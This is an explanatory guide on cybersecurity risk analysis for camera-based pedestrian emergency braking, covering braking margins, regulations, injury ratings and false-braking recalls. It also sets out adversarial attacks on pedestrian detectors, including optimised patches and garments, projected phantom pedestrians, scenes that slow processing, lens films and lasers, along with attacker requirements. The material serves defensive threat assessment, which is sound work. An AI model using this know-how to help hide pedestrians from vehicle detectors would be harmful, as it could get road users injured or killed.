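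If a pedestrian first becomes visible 40 metres ahead, a car travelling at 40 km/h can go another 29.8 metres before it must brake to avoid a collision. That takes 2.7 seconds, during which the camera captures about 80 frames. At 60 km/h, the distance falls to 19.6 metres and the number of frames to about 35. The table also covers shorter sight distances and a speed of 73 km/h.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Frames left, visible at 40 m | Visible at 25 m | Visible at 15 m |
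|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 10.2 m | 80 | 40 | 13 |
| 60 km/h | 20.4 m | 35 | 8 | none |
| 73 km/h | 28.9 m | 16 | none | none |

"None" means the car cannot stop in time even if everything works. The short distances are realistic. In the test scenario that Berdich and Groza simulated, a child steps out from behind two parked cars that block the driver's view.

The calculation assumes the following.

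- The road is straight, flat and dry, and the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes.
- The pedestrian stays in the car's path at the same distance along the road, and all distances start at the front bumper.
- Full deceleration begins at once after the delay. In reality, brake pressure builds up gradually, and the 0.3 seconds have to include an allowance for this.
- The camera delivers every frame, and variant B takes as long to decide as variant A.
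- The frame counts include those that the tracker needs to establish a path. If it needs six, a car with 35 frames left must start detecting the pedestrian within the first 29 or so.

The number of frames depends considerably on deceleration. Berdich and Groza's simulated car decelerates at up to about 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than the car in the example. If a wet road limits deceleration to 6 metres per second squared, the 80 frames fall to about 71 and the 35 frames to about 21.

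The last useful braking point, as a time to collision, is *τ* + *v* / (2*a*), which is 0.92 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.23 seconds at 60 km/h. A fixed limit of one second would therefore be early enough at 40 km/h but too late at 60 km/h.

The number of frames an attacker has to spoil depends on when the attack happens, so none of these frame counts gives it. The car normally brakes only when a collision is close, so hiding the pedestrian early may achieve nothing if the detector recovers in time. Near the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, spoiling very few frames is enough. At 60 km/h, a braking request that comes one frame too late leads to a collision at about 11 km/h. A simulation needs time steps short enough to show this. Berdich and Groza's simulation uses steps of 0.1 seconds, or three frames of the example camera, so it cannot represent the loss of a single frame.

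### Speeds in the braking rules

The example speeds lie within the ranges that regulators and consumer tests use for pedestrian braking.

| Rule | Status | Speeds for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152 | Condition for vehicle approval where countries apply it | 20 to 60 km/h |
| US safety standard FMVSS 127 | Binding, with compliance due from September 2029 | About 10 to 73 km/h |
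| Euro NCAP | Consumer rating without legal force | 10 to 60 km/h in adult crossing tests, under the protocol used until 2025 |

UN Regulation No. 152 requires the system to demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared when it brakes for a pedestrian. At that minimum, again with a pedestrian visible at 40 metres, the example car would have about 65 frames left from 40 km/h and only 13 from 60 km/h. A car that meets this requirement could therefore be much easier to attack than the example car.

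The US range is the widest of the three. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* gives it as 6.2 to 45.3 miles per hour (10 to 73 km/h). Within this range, the system must brake when a collision with a person is imminent, but braking at 73 km/h does not always stop the car in time. The standard separately requires cars to avoid contact in a set of test scenarios. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, systems must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

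The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its automatic emergency braking standard for light vehicles in May 2024 and amended it that November. The amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected the obstructed-pedestrian scenario, among other things. Most manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later.

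On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The proposed rule is open for comment until 60 days after its publication, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the change as final. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that an industry lawsuit against the standard is also pending. Until NHTSA adopts a final rule, a team should plan for 2029 and record the possible change.

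NHTSA justifies the delay partly by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These conditions also help an attacker, who has fewer frames to corrupt at high speed and a weaker image to defeat in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and proposing procedures to verify that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. These procedures would cover a dead camera, but probably not a working camera with an adversarial patch in view.

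Euro NCAP has regrouped its tests for its 2026 ratings and now assesses pedestrian braking under crash avoidance. The speed range differs between scenarios, such as a child stepping out or an adult walking along the road, so the item definition should cite the scenario and protocol version with each speed.

These rules limit how far a manufacturer can reduce the item's functions to avoid an attack. For example, switching off pedestrian braking above 40 km/h could lower the risk of false braking, but the car would no longer meet UN Regulation No. 152.

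## Rating the harm of missed pedestrians and of false braking

A damage scenario specifies a road user and what happens to them. One scenario for the object list in the example car could read: "The list omits a pedestrian, the car does not brake, and it hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h." The team rates how bad that outcome is before considering how hard it would be for an attacker to cause.

### Four categories and four levels

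The team rates each of the four impact categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe, from the road user's point of view. The cost of a recall therefore does not count as a financial impact, because the manufacturer bears it. However, a team may add further categories if it can justify them, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain.

An annex of ISO/SAE 21434 gives example criteria for the impact levels. A financial loss is severe if the road user may never recover from it and moderate if it is an inconvenience. Operational impact is severe if the vehicle loses a core function, major if it loses an important function, and moderate if a function works less well. The privacy rating depends on how sensitive the data are and how easily they can be linked to a person.

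For safety, ISO/SAE 21434 refers to ISO 26262-3, which sorts injuries into four severity classes. An informative annex gives guide values for these classes based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for injuries that are almost always fatal. A scenario gets the highest class whose guide value it exceeds.

| Class | Injuries | Guide value | Safety rating |
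|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | | Negligible |
| S1 | Light to moderate | Over 10% chance of AIS 1 or higher | Moderate |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable | Over 10% chance of AIS 3 or higher | Major |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Over 10% chance of AIS 5 or higher | Severe |

These classes do not depend on the number of victims, so a manipulated detector in 100,000 cars gets the same "severe" rating as a patch that kills one person. EVITA, an earlier European project on the security of in-vehicle networks, rated severity from 0 to 4 and reserved 4 for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving several vehicles. A manufacturer could add a category for the number of vehicles affected, which would separate attacks on the model from attacks staged at one street corner. Anyone reusing old EVITA ratings has to convert them, because a 3 on that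 scale is not the same as S3.

### Injury risk at the example speeds

A pedestrian hit by a car of median height has a 9% risk of serious injury at 24 km/h and a 52% risk at 56 km/h, according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*. Carrier Management (2024) reports from the same research an 18% risk of serious injury at 32 km/h and a 46% risk of at least a moderate injury, such as a concussion.

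To estimate the risk of death, the team can use the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011). According to its results, as quoted in Estero Today's *Speed kills*, the average risk of death reaches 10% at 37 km/h, 25% at 51 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. Straight-line interpolation between those points gives these approximate values for the example car.

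| Impact speed | Serious injury (IIHS) | Severe injury (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety) | Death (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 km/h | 13% | 13% | Under 10% |
| 40 km/h | 29% | 31% | 13% |
| 60 km/h | Over 52% | 70% | 38% |

The risk of death is only a rough substitute for the risk of an AIS 5 or 6 injury, but it is the closest published figure here. It puts 60 km/h clearly in S3. At 40 km/h the risk is only just above the 10% mark, so the choice of data could decide the rating. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) combines impact speed with the height of the vehicle's front end, because a higher front strikes higher on the body. IIHS found that risk also rises more steeply with speed for pickups than for cars. European cars tend to have lower fronts than American pickups and SUVs, so a curve for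 European traffic might put 40 km/h below the 10% mark.

Age often has the opposite effect, since the AAA Foundation's figures are averages across younger and older pedestrians, who differ greatly. The example rates 40 km/h as severe because the manufacturer cannot control who crosses the road. A team with good local data could defensibly choose "major" instead.

Late braking can fall into either class. If the example car travels at 60 km/h and starts to brake six frames after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h, which is S2 ("major"). With a delay of eleven frames, a sixth of a second longer, it hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h, which is S3 ("severe").

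### What false braking has done on real roads

When a car brakes without cause, the people at risk are its occupants and anyone behind it. NHTSA has files on several makes in which owners report this. None of these cases was an attack, so they are evidence of what can happen after false braking, but not of how easily someone could cause it.

The closest match to the example car is the recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026). Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because conservatively tuned front-camera software could make them brake earlier than drivers expected. The remedy was new camera software. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler trucks that may misidentify an object and stop. Daimler told the agency that most false activations are very short and reduce speed by about 8 km/h. One report involves a death. NHTSA was still gathering information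 on the trucks in April 2026, according to its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

Three more investigations, all by NHTSA, concern passenger cars. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the Volkswagen Atlas, a 2025 file with the same title covers the Honda Insight and Passport, and a separate file covers the Honda CR-V and Accord.

| Vehicles | Reports | With a crash | With an alleged injury |
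|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 376 | 4 | 4 injuries in total |
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA, plus others | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 (the file gives both) |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 264 | 2 | 8 |

These numbers can't be read as accident rates, because owners decide whether to report and many of the claims are unconfirmed. Honda and Volkswagen also both argued that some customers did not understand the system's limits. But the files do show that the harm is not limited to rear-end collisions. For the Atlas and for the CR-V and Accord, more reports allege an injury than a crash, so the braking itself presumably hurt some occupants.

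Adding a radar does not rule out false braking. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose software placed the radar too far to the left, so objects in the next lane could trigger the brakes. Nobody had reported an injury.

A much larger set of complaints involved no known collision. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas after 25,900 reports. The inquiry covered adaptive cruise control and related functions, which NHTSA distinguishes from AEB. The cars typically lost 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Losing 24 km/h in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared, little more than a third of what the example car reaches in an emergency stop. The inquiry is therefore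 only weak evidence that false emergency braking is harmless.

Suppose the car falsely brakes to a standstill from 60 km/h while another car follows one second behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at about 28 km/h. Belted occupants would probably have slight injuries, which suggests a rating of "moderate". But the scenario doesn't specify the following vehicle, and the outcome could be much worse for a motorcyclist, or for the car's own occupants if a loaded truck hits them. The example therefore uses "major". A team could also split the scenario by type of following vehicle and rate each version.

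### Ratings for the example car

| Damage scenario | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h without braking | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
| The car hits a pedestrian at 60 km/h without braking | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
| The car brakes late from 60 km/h and hits a pedestrian at 28 km/h | Major | Moderate | Moderate | Negligible |
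| The car brakes for nobody and the vehicle behind runs into it | Major | Moderate | Major | Negligible |
| After repeated false braking, the driver switches AEB off | Negligible | Negligible | Major | Negligible |

Only the safety ratings for pedestrian collisions are based on published injury data. The other ratings are judgements, and another team could reasonably set some of them one level higher or lower.

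The last row is the most debatable. Switching AEB off injures nobody by itself, but the driver loses an important function, possibly for months. If the car then hits a pedestrian whom AEB would have avoided, the harm is the same as in the first two rows. The example rates the loss of AEB as operational and adds a cross-reference to the unbraked collisions, so that the team does not count the same death twice. If the car switches AEB back on at every start, the loss lasts for one journey and a rating of "moderate" would be enough. Manufacturers could gauge how serious the problem is by recording how often drivers switch AEB off after a false alarm.

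### Does suppressing a backup cause the harm?

There is a serious objection to the "severe" rating in the first two rows. AEB brakes only when the driver has not reacted. On this view, the driver's inattention causes the collision, and the attack only removes a backup that many older cars never had. A car with suppressed AEB is about as dangerous as a car without AEB, and people legally drive those every day. The safety impact would therefore be negligible, or moderate at most, and the main loss would be operational.

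The alternative is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the attack. The example car, travelling at 40 km/h, would have stopped for a pedestrian visible 40 metres ahead, but with a patch on the pedestrian's jacket, it hits them and leaves them badly hurt or dead. An impact rating is meant to capture this harm to road users, whatever share of the blame falls on the driver.

An attacker can also choose the place and time. A dark road with parked vans makes it easier to hide a pedestrian from the camera, and the driver is likely to see the pedestrian late there too. Some drivers may also watch the road less closely because they know the car can brake. The objection assumes that the driver remains an effective safeguard during the attack, which is doubtful in these situations.

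Comparing the outcomes with and without the attack does not always support a high rating. Suppose a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead of the example car at 73 km/h. The car would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h with working AEB and at 73 km/h with AEB suppressed, so the attack raises the impact rating from major to severe. If the pedestrian appears at 15 metres, working AEB only slows the car to about 57 km/h. The rating is then severe with or without the attack, so the team should not attribute the whole collision to the attacker.

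For a driven car, the comparison is the better basis if the damage scenario includes the words "and the driver does not brake". The objection still leaves a real problem, because neither impact nor attack feasibility measures how often drivers fail to brake, which affects how many people an attack would hurt. EVITA had a separate factor for this, called controllability, with four levels from accidents that an average person could avoid to accidents that nobody could. In a TARA under ISO/SAE 21434, the team can record the inattentive driver as a condition that the attack path depends on. Lowering the impact rating instead would hide the assumption, because a reader could not tell whether the team expected a mild injury or an alert driver.

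The objection does not apply to a car with no driver, because the vehicle must brake for pedestrians itself and nobody is there to notice any that the detector missed.

| Damage scenario | Driven car, AEB as a mere backup | Driven car, compared with working AEB | Car with no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbraked collision at 40 km/h | Negligible to moderate | Severe, if the driver does not brake | Severe |
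| Late braking, collision at 28 km/h | Negligible to moderate | Major, if the driver does not brake | Major |
| False braking, rear-end collision | Major | Major | Major |

The rating for false braking stays the same throughout because the car creates the danger even when the driver is attentive. Removing the driver may still increase the harm within that rating, since nobody can override the brakes with the accelerator. According to Land Line, the engineering professor Missy Cummings found that driverless cars also brake abruptly for no reason.

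### Two rating errors

One common error is to rate the detector's behaviour instead of the harm to the road user. For example, an analyst might rate "The detector misses the pedestrian in 40% of frames" as severe, but this describes no harm. The pedestrian may stay on the pavement, or the missed frames may come so early in the approach that the car still stops in time. The Tesla inquiry, with 25,900 reports and no known collision, shows how much errors and harm can differ. One simple check is whether the injured person's family would understand the statement, as they would "Your relative was hit at 40 km/h" but not a percentage of frames.

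The other error is averaging the four categories. If negligible counts as 0 and severe as 3, the unbraked collision at 40 km/h scores 3 for safety, 2 for financial, 1 for operational and 0 for privacy. The average is 1.5, halfway between moderate and major, for an event that kills roughly one pedestrian in eight. The privacy score lowers the average because a braking system holds little personal data, which has no bearing on how badly the pedestrian is hurt. Adding a fifth category that also scored 0 would lower the average to 1.2, although the collision would be just as harmful.

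EVITA avoids this by giving each category its own risk level and specifying no formula to merge them. The team can do the same here by carrying all four ratings forward to the risk calculation and, if it needs a single figure for sorting, using the highest.

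## Attacks worn or placed in the camera's view

An attacker can change what the camera sees without touching the car, its network or its software. They can put a computed pattern on clothing or on something near the crossing to hide a pedestrian, or show the camera a picture of a person to make the car brake when no one is there. Some scenes might also slow the detector enough that a correct result arrives too late.

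### How an adversarial patch works

The attacker starts with a detector whose weights they have, a collection of photographs of people, and a patch of random colours. Software pastes the patch onto the people in the photographs, runs the detector, and works out for every point of the patch which change of colour would lower the person scores. It makes those changes in small steps and repeats the process until the scores stop falling. In general form, it looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

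mean of *s*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *c*)) over many *x* and *c*, plus *λR*(*p*).

- *s* is the detector's confidence that it sees a person.
- *x* is a photograph. People differ in build, pose and dress, so a pattern computed on one photograph would probably fail on the next person.
- *c* stands for the viewing conditions, such as angle, distance, light, camera noise and folds in the cloth. The software draws new conditions for each photograph, which favours patterns that work under most of them.
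- *A* pastes the pattern into the photograph as it would look under those conditions.
- *R* is a penalty on the pattern itself. It rises if the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce, or abrupt changes between neighbouring points, which tend to get lost between printer and camera. The weight *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

Averaging the detection score over frames is a weakness for the attacker. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5. A pattern that holds the score at 0.45 in every frame has the same mean as one that produces 0.1 in half the frames and 0.8 in the rest, but the first hides the person in every frame and the second in only half. An attack on emergency braking needs unbroken runs of hidden frames, which the formula does not account for.

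The method also requires the weights of some detector, though not necessarily the one in the car. An attack computed on a substitute is called black-box here, but Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call it grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers who query the target and learn from its outputs. Anyone comparing papers has to check which meaning each one uses.

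### From a cardboard sign to whole garments

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, believed they were the first to attack person detection in this way. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike. Thys et al. attacked YOLOv2, an early version of a fast detector that makes all its predictions in one pass over the image. They pasted patches into photographs of pedestrians whom YOLOv2 had detected and measured the share it still detected. The best patch reduced this share from 100% to 26%. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the effect.

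They also printed a patch on a board about 40 cm wide and filmed people holding it. The patch seemed to work well when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. It transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design that first proposes regions and then classifies them.

A rigid board is awkward to carry across a road. Later researchers moved the pattern to T-shirts and modelled how fabric deforms. They then covered whole garments with a repeating texture so that part of it faces the camera from any side. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) also describes sets of patches for the face, arms and legs.

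The original success rates are hard to compare because they come from different scenes. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the published patterns and its own side by side in simulation. All the computed patterns in this table targeted YOLOv2, and the figures give the share of images in which the attack succeeded.

| Pattern | On YOLOv2 | On Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 17% | 6% |
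| Random noise | 14% | 6% |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues (2019) | 53% | 26% |
| T-shirt (2020) | 50% | 25% |
| All-over texture (2022) | 40% | 20% |
| AdvSerial (2026) | 90% | 79% |

The older patterns clearly beat plain white, but they did not improve steadily from 2019 to 2022, and they lose about half of their effect on the second detector. The 79% for AdvSerial needs caution because, in a separate transfer test in the same paper, patterns computed on YOLO detectors succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases. The paper does not explain the difference.

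Whole garments have an advantage mainly when the wearer stands still, but a pedestrian in front of a car is usually walking. In the physical trials by Huang and colleagues, the detector found a person wearing the all-over texture in 8% of cases when standing and 53% when walking. For AdvSerial, the figures were 9% and 36%. Walking bends the pattern and exposes arms and legs that it doesn't cover.

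### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make patterns transfer better and last longer. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) simultaneously attack the detector's confidence, the position of the box, and the step that picks one box from several overlapping ones. They measure the effect by mean average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, and set the value without a patch to 100%. A patch computed for YOLOv9 reduced its score to 7%, while the 2019 method reduced it to 16%. Newer detectors are therefore still vulnerable to the old method, at least when the patch is pasted into the image digitally.

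Their physical tests are much less informative for a car. Volunteers wore a patch 24 cm wide at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, turned by at most 30 degrees. A camera like the one Huang and colleagues used, with 1,920 pixels across a field of view of about 88 degrees, renders an object roughly 1,000 × width / distance pixels wide. The patch is 160 pixels wide at 1.5 metres, but only 12 at 20.4 metres, where the example car has to begin stopping from 60 km/h. That is too few to show the pattern's fine detail. A narrower lens or a larger patch would give more pixels, but success within 1.5 metres is not evidence that the patch would work at braking distance.

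Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compute one patch on two detectors together to exploit weaknesses they share. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the patch reduced the average precision over three detectors to 28%. Plain white, grey and noise patches reduced it to between 50% and 56%, so comparing the 28% only with unpatched images would overstate the effect of the computed pattern. Average precision for the third detector, which was not used to compute the patch, fell to 32%. These figures cover all kinds of objects, not just people. The physical results are example images, mostly of vehicles.

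Huang and colleagues come closest to what an attacker on AEB would want. They add a term to the objective that penalises the pattern when the detector finds the person again, and the penalty grows with the number of frames the person had been hidden. At a simulated junction, the longest gap in detection was typically about 11 frames (0.37 seconds at the example car's frame rate) and at most about 29 on YOLOv2. The new term alone raised the success rate per image by less than three percentage points, so that rate is a poor measure of how many frames in a row a person stays hidden.

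Pedestrian detectors that use event cameras are also vulnerable. These cameras record only changes in brightness at each pixel and react much faster than ordinary ones. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, computed clothing textures that defeat one such detector, at least in simulation and with full access to the model.

### Why one test finds 75% and another less than 20%

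Huang and colleagues' main result is a 74.8% success rate with real printed garments and real cameras, although their count of 392 out of 525 images gives 74.7%. In contrast, when Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 13 published attacks on person detection against 48 detectors in *PADetBench*, most attacks had success rates below 20%. They used the CARLA driving simulator and 7,200 images per attack, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and eight viewing directions. The strongest attack was the all-over texture.

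The simulator does not weaken every attack, since some attacks on vehicle detection in the same benchmark exceeded 70%. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle patterns do better because their designers computed them on three-dimensional models, whereas most patterns against person detection are flat patches.

Much of the contrast probably comes from whether the pattern was designed for the detector it was tested on. The 74.8% is a white-box result, since Huang and colleagues computed the garment on YOLOv5n, a small detector from 2020, and tested it on the same detector. Lian and colleagues tested existing patterns on many detectors the patterns were not designed for, including much newer ones, and give this as one reason their rates are lower than those in the original papers. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they computed a pattern on YOLOv2 and tested it on YOLOv12n,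 from 2025, which still detected 92% of the people. PADetBench therefore mostly measures what a person can achieve with somebody else's pattern, while AdvSerial mostly measures what a specialist can achieve with a copy of the model.

The viewpoint also differs, though it is hard to say whether this favours the attacker or the car. Huang and colleagues mounted their cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, so outdoors they looked down at people at angles between about 10 and 45 degrees. The example car's camera sits at 1.3 metres and sees a pedestrian 20 metres away almost level. In one of their simulations, the pattern succeeded nearly always at any angle from level to 60 degrees, which suggests that a low camera would not protect the car. But when they ran the method in PADetBench's scenes with the camera at 60 degrees, the detector missed the person in only 29% to 46% of sunny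 images, a success rate more than 50 percentage points lower than in the first simulation at that angle. Neither simulation substitutes for a trial from a moving car, where distance and angle change constantly. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, point out that an attack on driving has to keep working throughout such changes, and also against several combined sensors.

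The two papers also define success differently. Huang and colleagues count every image in which the detector gets the person wrong, whatever the reason. Lian and colleagues measure the share of previously detected people whom the attack hides, or 1 − *M*ₐ/*M*₀, where *M*ₐ and *M*₀ are the detection rates with and without the attack. The two measures differ widely when the detector performs poorly even without the attack. The table below converts the results of Huang and colleagues in PADetBench's scenes, for the pattern they computed on YOLOv5, between the two measures. The conversion is approximate because the benchmark averages detection rates slightly differently.

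| Scene | Missed in ordinary clothing | Missed in the pattern | Success as a relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 6% | 35% | 31% |
| Heavy rain | 7% | 28% | 22% |
| Clear night | 31% | 67% | 52% |
| Fog | 26% | 69% | 58% |

At night, nearly half of the 67% would have happened without any attack. In rain, the result is close to the benchmark's usual range.

The detector's confidence threshold matters just as much. Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector misses the person throughout a whole sequence. The same texture succeeded in 63% of sequences at a threshold of 0.25, 30% at 0.1 and 1% at 0.01. The same clothing can therefore look like a strong attack or a hopeless one, depending on the threshold used in a paper. For the example car, only results at the threshold its engineers have set are relevant.

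In a risk analysis, the low rates are a fair guide to the threat from a copied pattern used on an unknown detector. The high rate is a better guide for an attacker who has obtained the weights, and using the benchmark average for that case would be unwise. Both kinds of rate count single images, so separate tests are needed to show whether the missed detections affect braking.

### Patterns beside the pedestrian

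An attack with a worn pattern requires someone to step in front of a car while wearing it, and that person either accepts a serious risk or does not know what the clothing does. A pattern on a poster or parked van near a crossing requires no wearer and could endanger everyone who crosses there.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes a patch that makes a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch appears. Evidence for traffic is limited. When Zhu and colleagues placed their patches on the sides and backs of simulated trucks, the detector misplaced boxes and detected objects that were not there, but they give only examples and no rate for pedestrians.

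A placed pattern, such as a poster, also has to stay in the picture with the pedestrian as the car approaches, and its size and position relative to the pedestrian keep changing, whereas a pattern on a jacket moves with the pedestrian. An analyst can reasonably treat the poster as the technically harder attack, but one with more possible victims and less risk for the attacker.

### Projected and displayed pedestrians

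An attacker can cause false braking without an adversarial pattern. Detectors learn from pictures of people, so a good picture of a person is likely to get a high score. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a production Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot braked for it. The car also stopped in the road when they inserted a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a split second. Autopilot is a different function from AEB, and later software may react differently.

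The attacker needs no access to the model and no machine-learning skill, only a projector or control of a screen. But a projector needs darkness or a shaded surface, and the figure must appear to stand in the car's path long enough for the tracker to confirm it. If the example car's tracker needs six frames, that takes a fifth of a second.

Geometry limits projection onto the road too. To a camera 1.3 metres above the ground, a figure projected onto the road from 15 to 20 metres ahead looks like an upright figure only 33 cm tall. It looks taller as the car gets closer, but by then little time is left, and the car may already have slowed. A picture on an upright surface keeps its proportions, but most such surfaces stand beside the road, where the tracker should predict no collision. Bends and junctions are exceptions, because the car briefly points at things it will not hit.

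In variant B, a projected figure should not cause braking if both sensors have to agree, because it reflects no radar waves of its own. A cardboard figure might, because the stand or the wall behind it may return a radar echo.

### Delay through scene content

An attack can also delay detection without hiding any pedestrian. Many detectors end with non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes. A simple version compares every pair of candidate boxes, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* candidates. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates and about 50 million for 10,000. A scene with very many person-like shapes could therefore slow the processing of each frame, even if the detector later rejects most of them.

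At 30 frames per second, the example car has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If a crowded picture increased the processing time to 100 milliseconds, the decision logic would work with images 67 milliseconds older than planned. At 60 km/h, the car covers 1.1 metres in that time. Near the last moment for braking, that distance is enough to turn a near miss into a low-speed collision.

None of the patch studies in this section measured processing time, so it is unclear whether a printed surface could produce enough candidates to cause a delay from a realistic distance. The detector's design may also rule out the attack. YOLOv10, for instance, works without non-maximum suppression, and other designs process only a fixed number of candidates. A fixed limit keeps processing time constant, but if it is too low, decoys with higher scores could crowd out a real pedestrian and cause a missed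 detection instead of a delay. An ordinary crowd or a shop window full of mannequins could have a similar effect, so the SOTIF team should examine the same weakness.

Patches can also cause delay in simpler ways. If a patch works at long range but fails close up, the detector finds the pedestrian too late. A patch that shifts the lower edge of the bounding box, as the second part of the attack by Yan and colleagues might, can distort the distance estimate.

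### What each kind of attack requires

The attack path should specify which of these versions it covers, because "adversarial clothing" can involve anything from copying a print to running a research project. The entries for skill and equipment are judgements based on the studies above. Reflective strips are included for comparison. They need no computation, and the IIHS track tests are stronger evidence of changed braking than any result cited here for a computed garment.

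| Attack | Access | Skill | Equipment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied pattern on clothing | None to the car or model | Little | Ordinary printing | The detector shares the weakness, and enough of the pattern faces the camera |
| Pattern computed on a substitute | None to the target model | Machine learning | A powerful graphics processor, printing, cameras for trials | The pattern transfers to the target |
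| Pattern computed on the target | The detector's weights | Machine learning, and extraction of the weights if nobody has leaked them | As above, plus whatever extraction takes | The car still runs the same weights |
| Pattern on a poster or vehicle | As for clothing | As for clothing, with more trials | Large-format printing | Pattern and pedestrian stay in view together |
| Projected or displayed person | A suitable place, or control of a screen | Little to moderate | Projector or display | Low light for projection, an apparent position in the car's path, and no veto by radar |
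| Scene that slows the detector | Knowledge of the software's timing and candidate limits | Machine learning and embedded software | Printing or a display, and a test system | Processing time rises with the number of candidates |
| Reflective strips | None | None | Clothing on general sale | Darkness, headlights and a susceptible car |

A specialist needs the detector's weights to design an attack, but someone copying that attack does not. Extracting the weights from one car exposes every car with the same software until the manufacturer changes the detector.

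## Attacks on the camera signal, the image link and the model

An attacker can also interfere with the camera, the data it sends, or the model that interprets that data. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic distinguish attacks that act before the sensing element from those that act after it. A light beam acts before it, because the sensor measures the beam like any other light. A radio signal picked up by a cable acts after it, so the image contains something that never came through the lens. An optical filter can weaken the beam but not the radio signal.

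### Films on the lens

A film on the lens, or on the windscreen right in front of it, is far out of focus, so each printed spot tints a broad, blurred region of the image. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), Zolfi and colleagues printed several oval shapes on transparent paper, because nobody can align single pixels on a lens. They optimised the shapes to hide every object of one chosen class while the detector still found other classes. A driver would have little reason to suspect a car that still reacts to other vehicles. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a simpler film. An attacker can optimise its properties, such as width and transparency, without access to the detector's internals.

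Both papers assume that the attacker can touch the lens, for example in the supply chain. The example car's lens sits behind the windscreen, so a passer-by could reach only the outside of the glass, where rain and wipers would soon wear the film down. A film also leaves the same marks in every frame, which software could look for.

### Lasers and other light

A strong beam of light can saturate the image sensor and turn large parts of the picture white. Cao and colleagues date an early experiment in blinding a vehicle camera to 2015. Köhler and colleagues call a laser a cheap and effective way to disable driver assistance. Blinding the camera causes a loss of availability, which the car can detect fairly easily.

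More controlled attacks exploit the way many sensors read their rows one after another. A beam that flickers at the right moments brightens only some rows. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers used a finely controlled laser to change the colour of a traffic light in the camera's image.

*GhostImage* (2020) uses light that reflects between the glass surfaces of a lens and forms a faint false image elsewhere in the picture. The attacker shapes the beam so that this reflection resembles a chosen object. The experiments included a home security camera and targeted image classifiers, which name the object in an already cropped picture. The experiments don't show that the reflection would make a detector report or miss a pedestrian.

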